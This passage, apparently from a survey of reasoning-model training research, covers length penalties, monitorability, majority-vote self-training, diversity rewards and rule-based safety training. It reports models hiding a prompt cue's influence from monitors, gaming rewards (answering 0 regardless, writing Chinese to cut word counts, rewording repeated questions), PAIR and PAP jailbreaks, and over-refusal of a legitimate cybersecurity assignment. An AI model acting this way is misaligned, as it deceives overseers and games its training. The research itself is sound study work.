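Aggarwal and Welleck's model followed its length targets more closely. Its average output length was within about 3% of the target on math and within 20–40% on other subjects. The exact-target version was about one point less accurate than the same model trained without targets, and L1-Max was as accurate as the model trained without targets.

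*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. The hard budget and the group penalty shortened the reasoning by 32% to 84% while keeping accuracy on MATH-500 between 90% and 93%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by one to four points. L1 performed much worse than in the original experiments. With a 512-token target, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from around 90% to 68% or 69% on all three models. Olmo3-7B barely learned to follow targets, averaging 1,422 tokens and 67% accuracy when the target was 3,000 tokens.

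### Readable text and informative text

Shorter reasoning can still be readable. Hou and colleagues measured its *perplexity*, which is low when another language model can easily predict the text. Perplexity hardly changed (e.g. from 1.91 to 1.90 for the first model), so the reasoning hadn't turned into private shorthand or a jumble of languages. But perplexity measures only fluency, and a sham rationale can be as fluent as a sound one. Phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, and those that signal checking became slightly rarer.

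Lewis-Lim and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, tested whether the shortened reasoning still helps someone oversee the model. They measured two properties.

*Faithfulness* is how well a rationale reflects what actually determines the model's answers. The researchers tested it by prediction. In one task, the model reads a description of a patient, reasons about it and predicts whether the patient has diabetes. Another language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will answer for a similar patient. It guesses once knowing only the original question and answer, and once after also reading the rationale. If its accuracy is a_no without the rationale and a_cot with it, faithfulness is

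(a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For Olmo3-7B before training, the rationale raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. This gain of 13.7 percentage points is 38.4% of the possible 35.8-point improvement.

*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the rationale can detect a given property of the model's behavior. Here the researchers added a cue to the prompt, such as the user's political views or a claim that most doctors choose a certain wrong diagnosis. A monitor, which was another language model, read only the rationale and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score is

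TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

TNR₀ is the share of responses to prompts without the cue that the monitor leaves unflagged, and TNR₁ is the same share for responses where the model saw the cue but didn't follow it. TPR is the detection rate, adjusted because the model would sometimes give the cued answer even without the cue. If the cue raises the frequency of that answer from 20% to 50%, it accounts for at least 30 of every 50 cued answers, or 60%. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers then has a TPR of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If both TNRs are 0.9, the score is 0.675.

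### Faithfulness and consistency

The researchers tested each model with the hard budget, with the group penalty, and with L1 at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 settings. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of them. The table shows some of the results, averaged over seven prediction and decision tasks. *Consistency* is the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common answer.

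| Model | Training | Change in length | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | | 29.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | hard budget | −42% | 29.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | group penalty | −65% | 33.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | none | | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | group penalty | −75% | 23.0% | 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B | none | | 38.4% | 91.9% |
| Olmo3-7B | hard budget | −29% | 38.5% | 91.5% |
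| Olmo3-7B | L1, 1,000 tokens | about −70% | 21.3% | 84.4% |

Similar cuts in length had opposite effects on different models. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness tracked changes in consistency (ρ = 0.87) much more closely than changes in length (ρ = 0.46). This makes sense because inconsistent answers are hard to predict. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 60% of the time, a predictor can't be right more than 60% of the time, however good the rationale is.

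Olmo3-7B's faithfulness on diabetes prediction fell from 76.7% to 11.8% after L1 training with a 1,000-token target. Before training, the model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its rationales named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, its rationales still emphasized glucose, but its answers no longer followed it reliably. It answered yes for 91% of patients with diabetic glucose, about half of those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose.

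Qwen3-8B's L1 results are further evidence that brevity wasn't the main problem. When the same trained model was prompted to reason at greater length, its faithfulness fell from 30.6% with a target of 512 tokens to 26.4% with 1,000 and 25.3% with 3,000. L1 also reduced accuracy on math, so some of the lost faithfulness may come from training that went badly in general. The correlations are based on less evidence than they seem to be, because the 15 settings involve only nine trained models, with each L1 model counted three times.

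Training made the rationales worse in the cases where a supervisor would most want to know what the model relies on, namely those where a small change to the question changed the model's answer. In these cases, reading the original rationale made predictors slightly less accurate even before training. After training, it lowered their accuracy by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Detecting outside influence

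Monitorability declined less. On questions where the cue was a user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest rationales still began by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

The medical cues were harder to detect. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but by more than 0.2 on all three models with the 512-token target. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model's (ρ = 0.68), rather than on how long the reasoning was. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target produced longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with the hard budget, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

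The cue's influence became hidden in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40%, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as support for a conclusion reached on medical grounds, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect." Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Some models also became more likely to follow a cue. After training with the group penalty, Olmo3-7B's tendency to follow the claim about what doctors usually diagnose rose from 0.25 to 0.39.

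None of this measures reward hacking, since the scoring rule during training had nothing to do with cues or user profiles. The study also leaves out long tasks for AI agents, because even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't reliably complete the available tests.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a case in which a model hacked the length penalty. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalized reasoning by its word count, and models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would count a whole sentence as one or two. The measured word count fell as intended, but the reasoning wasn't necessarily any shorter, and a supervisor who reads only English could no longer check it. Counting tokens closes this loophole, but it doesn't measure whether a supervisor can read the text either. The penalty had no consistent effect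 on monitorability in that study, perhaps because a language model acting as monitor can read Chinese.

### Long reasoning and likelihood-based rewards

Length can also weaken the reward itself. Some questions have a reference answer but no program that can recognize every correct way of phrasing it. One solution is to reward a rationale z by how probable it makes the reference answer y*:

R(z) = p(y*|x, z)

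The sham rationale earns nearly all of this reward because the answer 45 is almost certain once the model has written "40 + 5 = 45". In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from models that work with images and text that these probabilities increasingly reflect agreement with the written reasoning instead of correctness. They suggest that a long enough rationale may determine the answer whether or not the reasoning is sound.

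If so, length could inflate the reward. Kao and colleagues, however, measured a loss of contrast, which they call *posterior concentration*. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write eight responses to each of 128 questions from each of two benchmarks. As responses got longer, the rewards for correct and incorrect answers moved closer together, and rewards varied less among attempts at the same question. GRPO learns from those differences after dividing them by the rewards' standard deviation, so two attempts with rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 affect the model as strongly as two with 0.9 and 0.3. Training can therefore amplify noise when the rewards are nearly equal.

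The theoretical explanation starts from an identity:

log p(y*|x, z) = log p(z, y*|x) − log p(z|x)

The log-probability of a long text that a model writes itself tends to be close to a value that depends mainly on length. If that were true of both terms on the right, rationales of equal length would earn equal rewards. But the proof assumes most of this conclusion. It defines a remainder, which equals log p(y*|x, z) plus a quantity W that depends only on length, and assumes that this remainder becomes the same for different rationales. For rationales of equal length, this means assuming that their rewards become equal. The proof adds that W rarely changes much between nearby lengths if the model's average uncertainty per token eventually stops rising. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when the assumption about the remainder holds.

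The case therefore rests on the measurements, which don't separate length from difficulty. Hard questions tend to produce long responses, and the rewards might be concentrated in a narrow range because all the attempts fail. Kao and colleagues found that the model was more uncertain before it began to reason on questions with concentrated rewards, which fits this explanation too.

### A penalty that switches on

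Kao and colleagues' remedy penalizes length only when the likelihood reward has stopped being informative. A group of attempts qualifies if even its shortest rationale is long for the current batch and the gap between its highest and lowest rewards is small. Each rationale of length n then loses

w·(n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)

with w at 0.5 for most of training. Attempts of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens lose 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Since their likelihood rewards are nearly equal, length decides almost entirely which attempt training favors.

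The full method also skips many questions on which the model is uncertain. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on seven benchmarks to 58.0%, compared with 56.2% for an earlier likelihood-based method. After 320 training steps, it had generated 62% fewer tokens. It was less accurate on GPQA's difficult science questions, scoring 40.7% against 43.4%. Kao and colleagues suggest that favoring short reasoning and easier questions may have left the model less prepared for problems that need more thought.

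The length penalty alone accounts for only a small part of the gain. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.9% to 79.5%, while combining it with question selection raised accuracy to 82.9%. The researchers measured accuracy and efficiency but didn't check whether the rationales became sounder, so the results don't show that the penalty reduced reward hacking.

Applying the penalty to every group, including those whose rewards were still informative, lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, from 61.1% to 57.6%. Restricting it to groups whose rewards were no longer informative, but starting it at the beginning of training, lowered accuracy more, to 52.5%. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a more severe failure, in which permanent length penalties made a model's reasoning collapse. A length penalty is therefore safest when it starts late and applies only where longer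 reasoning has stopped helping.

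## Keeping reasoning diverse when the model grades itself

Without an answer key, the reward in a self-training loop has to come from the model's own outputs. Researchers call this *label-free training*, and its most common form rewards attempts that match the majority answer. Agreement is a reasonable proxy for correctness at first, because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. But a model can also raise agreement simply by giving less varied answers, so several methods try to keep its outputs diverse during training.

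### Why a vote sharpens what the model already favors

One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of questions and have the current model write several solutions to each, typically 16 to 64.
2. For each question, find the most common final answer.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then repeat with the new model's votes.

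Let p(a) be the probability that the model answers a, and let m be its most common answer. With enough samples, the vote picks m, so the reward r is 1 for m and 0 for everything else. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the total to 1. The new odds of m against any other answer a are therefore

p′(m)/p′(a) = e^(1/β) · p(m)/p(a)

This formula doesn't include correctness. In the version of the bus problem where only one passenger gets on, the correct answer is 39 and the two arithmetic habits give 29. Suppose the model slightly favors 29, and each round doubles the weight of the winning answer.

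| | 29 (wrong) | 39 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After one round | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| After three rounds | 84% | 9% | 7% |

If the model had slightly favored 39, the same arithmetic would have pushed it toward the right answer.

The incentive is worse when the model trains on many questions. The reward is highest when all attempts at a question agree, so a model that gives one fixed answer to every question gets a perfect score.

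### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues tested this reward in a method they call Self-Rewarded Training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems without using the answers, and measured its accuracy on three other sets of competition problems. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's with each training set. With two of them (MATH and old AIME problems), it matched training with an answer key. With DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of what training with the answer key achieved.

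In training on DAPO, accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on MATH ended the same way after more than two passes through the data.

The model didn't collapse when the researchers trained it on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. It soon settled on one answer per problem, and accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that once all attempts at each of the 30 problems give the same answer, the rewards no longer differ, so training has nothing left to reinforce. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the model's attempts still differ, so the pressure toward giving the same answer to every problem continues.

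Three remedies worked. The first was to stop training early, using labels for 1% of the problems to detect when performance peaked. The second was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, which prevented the collapse over three passes and performed nearly as well as training on the full set with an answer key. The third was to pick the easy problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other, which worked about as well and needs no labels.

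The third remedy was to collect all the votes from the model before training and keep them fixed. A universal answer then gets almost no reward, because the labels don't change with the model. Accuracy was about the same as the peak reached with labels that changed during training.

### Right reasoning, then 0

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of exploitation in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

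They print two of its solutions from step 846. One question asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration. The model correctly works out 68.4 grams, then gives 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction that grows with speed. The model correctly derives τ₀/k, and again answers 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because every other attempt had also answered 0. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same behavior on a fractions problem, where a model trained by majority vote calculates 109 + 33 = 142 and then states that the value is 0.

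This reverses the original bus problem, where a faulty rationale led to the right answer. These solutions would pass a check of their steps but fail against an answer key. Without a key, a supervisor could still catch them by checking whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. The reward depended only on the last line, which may be why the rest of the solution remained intact.

How well majority voting works depends heavily on the model. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved reliably. Llama-3.2-3B could also learn from the vote, but only after the researchers fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked examples with full reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with just the final solutions didn't help.

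### Entropy, novelty and rephrased questions

The simplest diversity constraint is an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over many outputs. Entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model always writes the same thing. Its weakness as a bonus is that it treats all outputs alike. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, calculate the effect when correct rationales earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If the bonus has weight ε, each wrong rationale gets exp(−1/ε) times the probability of each correct one. With ε at 0.2, that is 0.7%. But if wrong rationales outnumber correct ones a thousand to one, the wrong ones together get 87% of the probability.

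A *novelty reward* favors outputs whose content differs from the rest. A third approach rewords the question and rewards answers that stay the same. This is meant to rule out agreement that depends on one wording, though it doesn't make the reasoning more diverse.

### EVOL-RL

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, combine the vote with a novelty reward in a method called EVOL-RL. It scores a group of solutions to one question as follows:

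1. Give −1 to any solution without a readable numerical answer.
2. Take a vote among the rest and split them into a majority group and a minority group.
3. Convert each rationale to a vector that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of every pair. Let s be a rationale's average similarity to its own group, and m its highest similarity to any other rationale. Its novelty is u = 1 − (s + m)/2.
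4. Rescale u within each group so that the least novel solution gets 0 and the most novel gets 1.
5. Give majority solutions 0.5 + 0.5u and minority solutions −1 + 0.5u, using the rescaled u.

The table applies this to five invented solutions to the original bus problem.

| Solution | Answer | s | m | Novelty before rescaling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.105 | 0.53 |
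| B | 45 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| C | 45 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 1.00 |
| D | 55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.300 | −1.00 |
| E | 31 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.380 | −0.50 |

A and B are near-duplicates, so each gets about half as much reward as C. Even the most novel minority solution gets less than any majority solution, so the model can't increase its reward just by being different. However, the reward doesn't depend on why C is different. If A and B are sound, C could be the sham rationale "40 + 5 = 45", which would stand out because it leaves out the bus.

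EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and loosens GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, so that rare successes have more effect. The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after label-free training on the MATH-500 problems. TTRL is an earlier method that uses the vote alone.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
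| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 10.0% | 28.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0% | 43.2% | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 12.1% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 34.8% |
| EVOL-RL without the looser limit | 12.2% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 31.3% |

Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16. This is strong evidence for the full method, but the contribution of each part is less certain. When Zhou and colleagues trained on the 2024 AIME instead, removing novelty hurt performance much less. Removing only the entropy bonus left the model performing about as it did before training, while removing both the bonus and the looser limit did less harm. This suggests that the parts interact or that the runs are noisy.

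The researchers also measured the share of questions with a wrong majority answer where at least one minority solution was right. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. This is the most direct evidence that variety could help correct the vote, because a wrong majority can only be overturned if the model still sometimes writes the right answer.

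### Co-rewarding

Co-rewarding changes where the labels come from, and has three versions. In the first, another model rewords every question, and the vote among answers to the reworded question supplies the label for the original, and vice versa. In the second, the labels come from a vote among answers from the *teacher*, a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step, the teacher's parameters are updated to a weighted average of 99% their old values and 1% the values in the model being trained. The weight on the old values rises to 99.99% by the end of training. The third version combines the first two.

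Here are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Reworded questions | 78.4% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Both | 81.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 17.7% |

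Zhang and colleagues highlight their 94.0% on GSM8K, which is higher than the score from training with the answer key. They measured the untrained model at 27.8%. Most of the apparent gain probably comes from learning the answer format that the test expected, because Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, measured the same untrained model at 89.1% on the same benchmark. On the three harder sets, training with the answer key still scored much higher.

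Rewording the questions prevented collapse on MATH but not on DAPO. The researchers suggest that MATH questions are better suited to rewording. More fundamentally, a model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to the reworded version, so the two votes still agree. On MATH, much of the benefit came from having more questions. Adding the reworded questions to ordinary majority voting raised the 8B model's average on the four benchmarks from 58.6% to 59.8%, and exchanging labels between the two versions raised it to 60.3%.

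The slow teacher was stable on both training sets. If the model starts answering 0, it earns no reward for doing so until the teacher also answers 0. Replacing half of the teacher takes about 69 steps at the starting rate and about 6,900 at the final rate. The slow teacher is the same idea as the anchor in constraint-driven learning. Completely freezing the teacher lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points on all four benchmarks in the table, whereas Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels did about as well as updated ones.

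### How training loses variety when the reward is right

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that three common training methods lose variety in different ways, even if every reward is correct. Take two correct rationales, a and b, with probabilities p_a and p_b. Without an entropy bonus, their ratio changes according to

d/dt log(p_a/p_b) = φ_a − φ_b

where φ is the score that the training method in effect gives each rationale. In the table, ρ is the total probability of all correct rationales.

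| Method | φ_a − φ_b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | (p_a − p_b)/ρ | the more common rationale takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | proportions stay the same, apart from random drift |
| DPO | positive if a is rarer than b | all correct rationales become equally common |

Under GRPO, the drift comes from training on small batches. A rationale that is missing by chance from a few batches becomes less likely, and nothing restores its probability, so over time the model settles on a small subset of rationales. DPO avoids this in theory, but it equalizes probability across individual texts rather than across methods. If nine correct rationales are rewordings of one method and a tenth uses another, the first method gets 90% of the probability.

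The proof assumes a finite list of possible rationales, each with a nonzero starting probability that training can adjust separately. It also assumes bounded rewards, very small training steps, and a tiny entropy bonus, if there is one. Real language models badly violate the assumption that each probability can be adjusted separately, because rationales share parameters and reinforcing one also changes the probability of similar ones.

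The result for STaR also depends on modeling the score as proportional to how common a rationale is. Common rationales then benefit twice, because they appear more often in the training data and also score higher. If each round instead fitted the kept rationales exactly, their proportions wouldn't change, so the 60–40 mix of sound and flawed bus rationales would stay at 60–40. STaR would then lose variety only through random drift, as GRPO does.

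The proposed remedy penalizes similarity among correct rationales, so it needs a verifier to identify which ones are correct. EVOL-RL can be seen as a label-free approximation that replaces the verifier with a majority vote.

### Variety on the surface

A model can also learn to exploit a diversity measure, as R-Zero's padded practice questions showed. R-Zero penalizes questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. The model had learned to reword the same problems. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits, for instance, can require the same equations as one about cars and wheels. The model had also learned to return to problems from earlier rounds, which the penalty didn't cover. GPT-4o, as an independent judge, classified 71% of new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at first and 84%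 later.

R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that would solve it and compares the programs. It also stores questions from earlier rounds. This lowered the judge's figure from 59% to 53%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average accuracy on mathematics rose to 52.6% over five rounds, while R-Zero's fell from 49.1% after three rounds to 42.9% after five.

These results concern the variety of questions, not of rationales. So do those of *OpenSIR* (2025), another system that writes its own problems. It scored 29.57 on mathematics with a reward for diverse problems and 26.84 without it. A wider range of problems can improve a model without making its reasoning about any one of them more varied.

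There is less evidence about rationales. Zhou and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. The share of pairs that used different mathematical approaches rose from 11.1% before EVOL-RL training to 22.2% after. This is encouraging, but the final figure is based on 51 pairs, and nearly four in five of them still used the same approach.

Variety can also be a bad sign. In tests by Rahman and colleagues with only eight training problems, Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on new problems. A judge found that Llama's reasoning often didn't support its answers, even when the answers were correct. Among solutions whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama's were no more varied than Qwen's.

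### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority-vote training often rivals training with an answer key, which is puzzling if a vote only sharpens what a model already favors. In October 2026, Wilson, Huang and Huang proposed in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes mostly cancel out. A model updates the same parameters for every question in a batch, and they found that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions account for the rest, so a wrong vote matters only if many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

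As an invented example, suppose a batch has 256 questions, each contributing 1 unit of movement in a shared, useful direction, and 77 of the votes are wrong, each adding an error of 5 units. If the errors point in random directions, they add up to about 44 units (5 × √77), which is small next to the 256 units of useful movement. If they all point the same way, they add up to 385 units and overwhelm it.

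Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models from two families and compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposing ones. After they corrected for noise from sampling questions, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the answer-key update was 1 within the margin of error for every model. They then corrupted an answer key, either by flipping rewards at random or by flipping the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions.

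| Rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Estimates slightly above 1 are sampling error.) Whether the errors follow a pattern matters much more than how many there are. This also explains how training on majority votes can correct the majority's mistakes. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce.

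Despite this argument, the two rewards aren't equivalent over a whole run. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with the answer key had raised it to 84.5%. The errors also accumulated slightly faster across steps than random errors would.

This doesn't contradict the collapses either. A habit of answering 0 is an error shared by every question, so it doesn't cancel. The runs in this study were also short, covering about 5,000 questions in 20 steps, whereas Self-Rewarded Training peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. And Self-Rewarded Training used only 16 questions per step, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the useful direction starts to dominate at around 40 or 50 questions. The models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

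### Exploitation and exploration

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps distinguish reward hacking from lost exploration. Adding EVOL-RL's three components to ordinary GRPO with an answer key raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on the 2024 AIME and 9.0 on the 2025 AIME. There was no vote to exploit, so these gains must have come from better exploration. Much of the label-free gain probably did too, since TTRL usually raised pass@1 while pass@16 fell, which is a loss of variety rather than reward hacking.

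EVOL-RL's reward also leaves in place the incentive to give every question the same answer. If all attempts at all questions ended in 0, all would be in the majority and earn at least 0.5, and those with the most varied reasoning would earn 1. A model could therefore score very well by writing different, sensible reasoning each time and then answering 0. The reported runs didn't end this way, but the reward doesn't prevent it.

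The diversity-decay theorem and OpenSIR's result concern only exploration, because neither involves a reward that rises as quality falls. R-Zero's falling penalty is a case of hacking, but the model exploited the diversity constraint itself. The best evidence on how to stop the model from exploiting the vote comes from fixed labels and the slow teacher, which work by keeping the labels out of the model's immediate control rather than by making its reasoning more diverse.

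## Holding reasoning to rules written or approved by people

Fixed labels and a slow teacher kept models from exploiting their own votes because the models couldn't quickly change the labels or the teacher. Models have even less influence over rules that people write, and these rules can cover questions with no answer key, such as when to refuse a request. But the rules are written in prose, and no simple program can test whether a paragraph of reasoning follows a privacy policy. The usual approach therefore relies on language models both to apply the rules and to judge the result.

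### Training with the rules, then without them

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, a reasoning model, to follow its safety policies:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Take prompts sorted into safety categories. Put the rules for each prompt's category in the system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's message), and have the model write reasoning that refers to those rules, followed by an answer.
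3. Have a judge, another language model with access to the rules, score the results. Keep the good ones.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to supply rewards.

People write the rules but don't have to write example reasoning or answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. In its reasoning, the model decodes the message, identifies the encoding as a trick, and finds that the policy forbids facilitating wrongdoing, so it refuses.

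Steps 2 to 4 resemble a round of posterior regularization. If z is the rationale, y the answer, and J is 1 for outputs the judge accepts and 0 for the rest, the training examples come from

q(z, y) ∝ p(z, y | x, rules) · J(z, y)

and fine-tuning fits p(z, y | x), the model without the rules in view, to q. However, q isn't the closest distribution that satisfies the rules, and nobody sets a bound on violations. Adding the rules to the prompt moves the model toward compliance by an amount that nobody controls.

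A model can still use the rules after they are deleted, because they stay the same from one question to the next and it can memorize them. Peng and colleagues found a problem with rationales written with the answer in view, where a model learned to reason as if it had information that it later lacked, but there the missing information was the answer to a new question, which the model couldn't have memorized. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) objects that fine-tuning a model to memorize rules in this way gives their text as much weight as the analysis that follows.

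Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also starts from written principles. A model drafts a response, critiques and revises it according to a principle, and then trains on the revisions. In a second phase, a model picks the better of two responses according to a principle, and these choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI objects that the principles are used only to produce training labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment instead includes the content of the rules in the reasoning that the model trains on. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought."

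### What the judge reads

The judge reads both the reasoning and the answer in step 3, when it filters the training examples. In step 5 it reads only the prompt and the final answer, because penalizing bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them, according to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact. A Chinese-language commentary, *LLMs之o3*, describes the judge as scoring the reasoning in both stages. But the commentary also reprints the introduction to OpenAI's paper, which calls the second stage "outcome-based RL", consistent with BlueDot Impact's account.

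The rules therefore constrain the reasoning only through the examples in step 4. During reinforcement learning, the judge, like an outcome check, gives full reward to a response whose reasoning misreads a policy if the answer complies with that policy.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two benchmarks, one of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and one of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both are needed because a model can do better on the first by refusing everything. o1 had a better trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much than the other models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because o1 differs from the other models in many ways, including its training to reason at length before answering.

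Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1* (a name unrelated to STaR), built a small open version of the method. They wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, apply them to 40,961 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether the reasoning applied only the relevant rules, and on whether the reasoning was coherent and consistent with the answer. Only 2,368 results (6%) scored 10 on all three, and the researchers reduced these to a balanced set of 1,000.

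Fine-tuning five models on this set, without reinforcement learning, raised their average share of safe responses by 40 points. A seven-billion-parameter model went from 45.4% to 93.3%. Average scores on mathematics, coding and science fell by about one point. But all four safety tests reward refusal, so a model that refused every request would have scored even higher. The reasoning also came from DeepSeek-R1, not from the models being trained, so this was closer to imitation than to self-training.

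### Detailed rules and worked cases

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that models learn better from cases that show how to apply a rule, much as courts rely on precedents as well as statutes. In their example, a model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" refuses to help an instructor who wants to set a cybersecurity assignment in which students attack a simple website that they host themselves.

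They first tested this without any training, by giving three models harmful requests with no safety instructions, with a detailed rulebook to cite, or with a brief rule (such as to reflect on social norms and the law) plus worked cases. Each request was either plain or rewritten by one of two jailbreak methods. PAIR uses another language model to keep revising a request until it works, and PAP disguises it with persuasion. The table shows how often the models complied, so lower is better.

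| Model | Attack | No instructions | Detailed rules | Brief rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | none | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAIR | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAP | 19.4% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | none | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAIR | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAP | 39.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | none | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
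| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 48.7% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Cases beat detailed rules in every comparison. But under attack, the LLaMA models were usually less safe when asked to reason about safety, whether with cases or detailed rules, than when given no instructions. Only Deepthought, the one reasoning model of the three, consistently benefited. The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules draw the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

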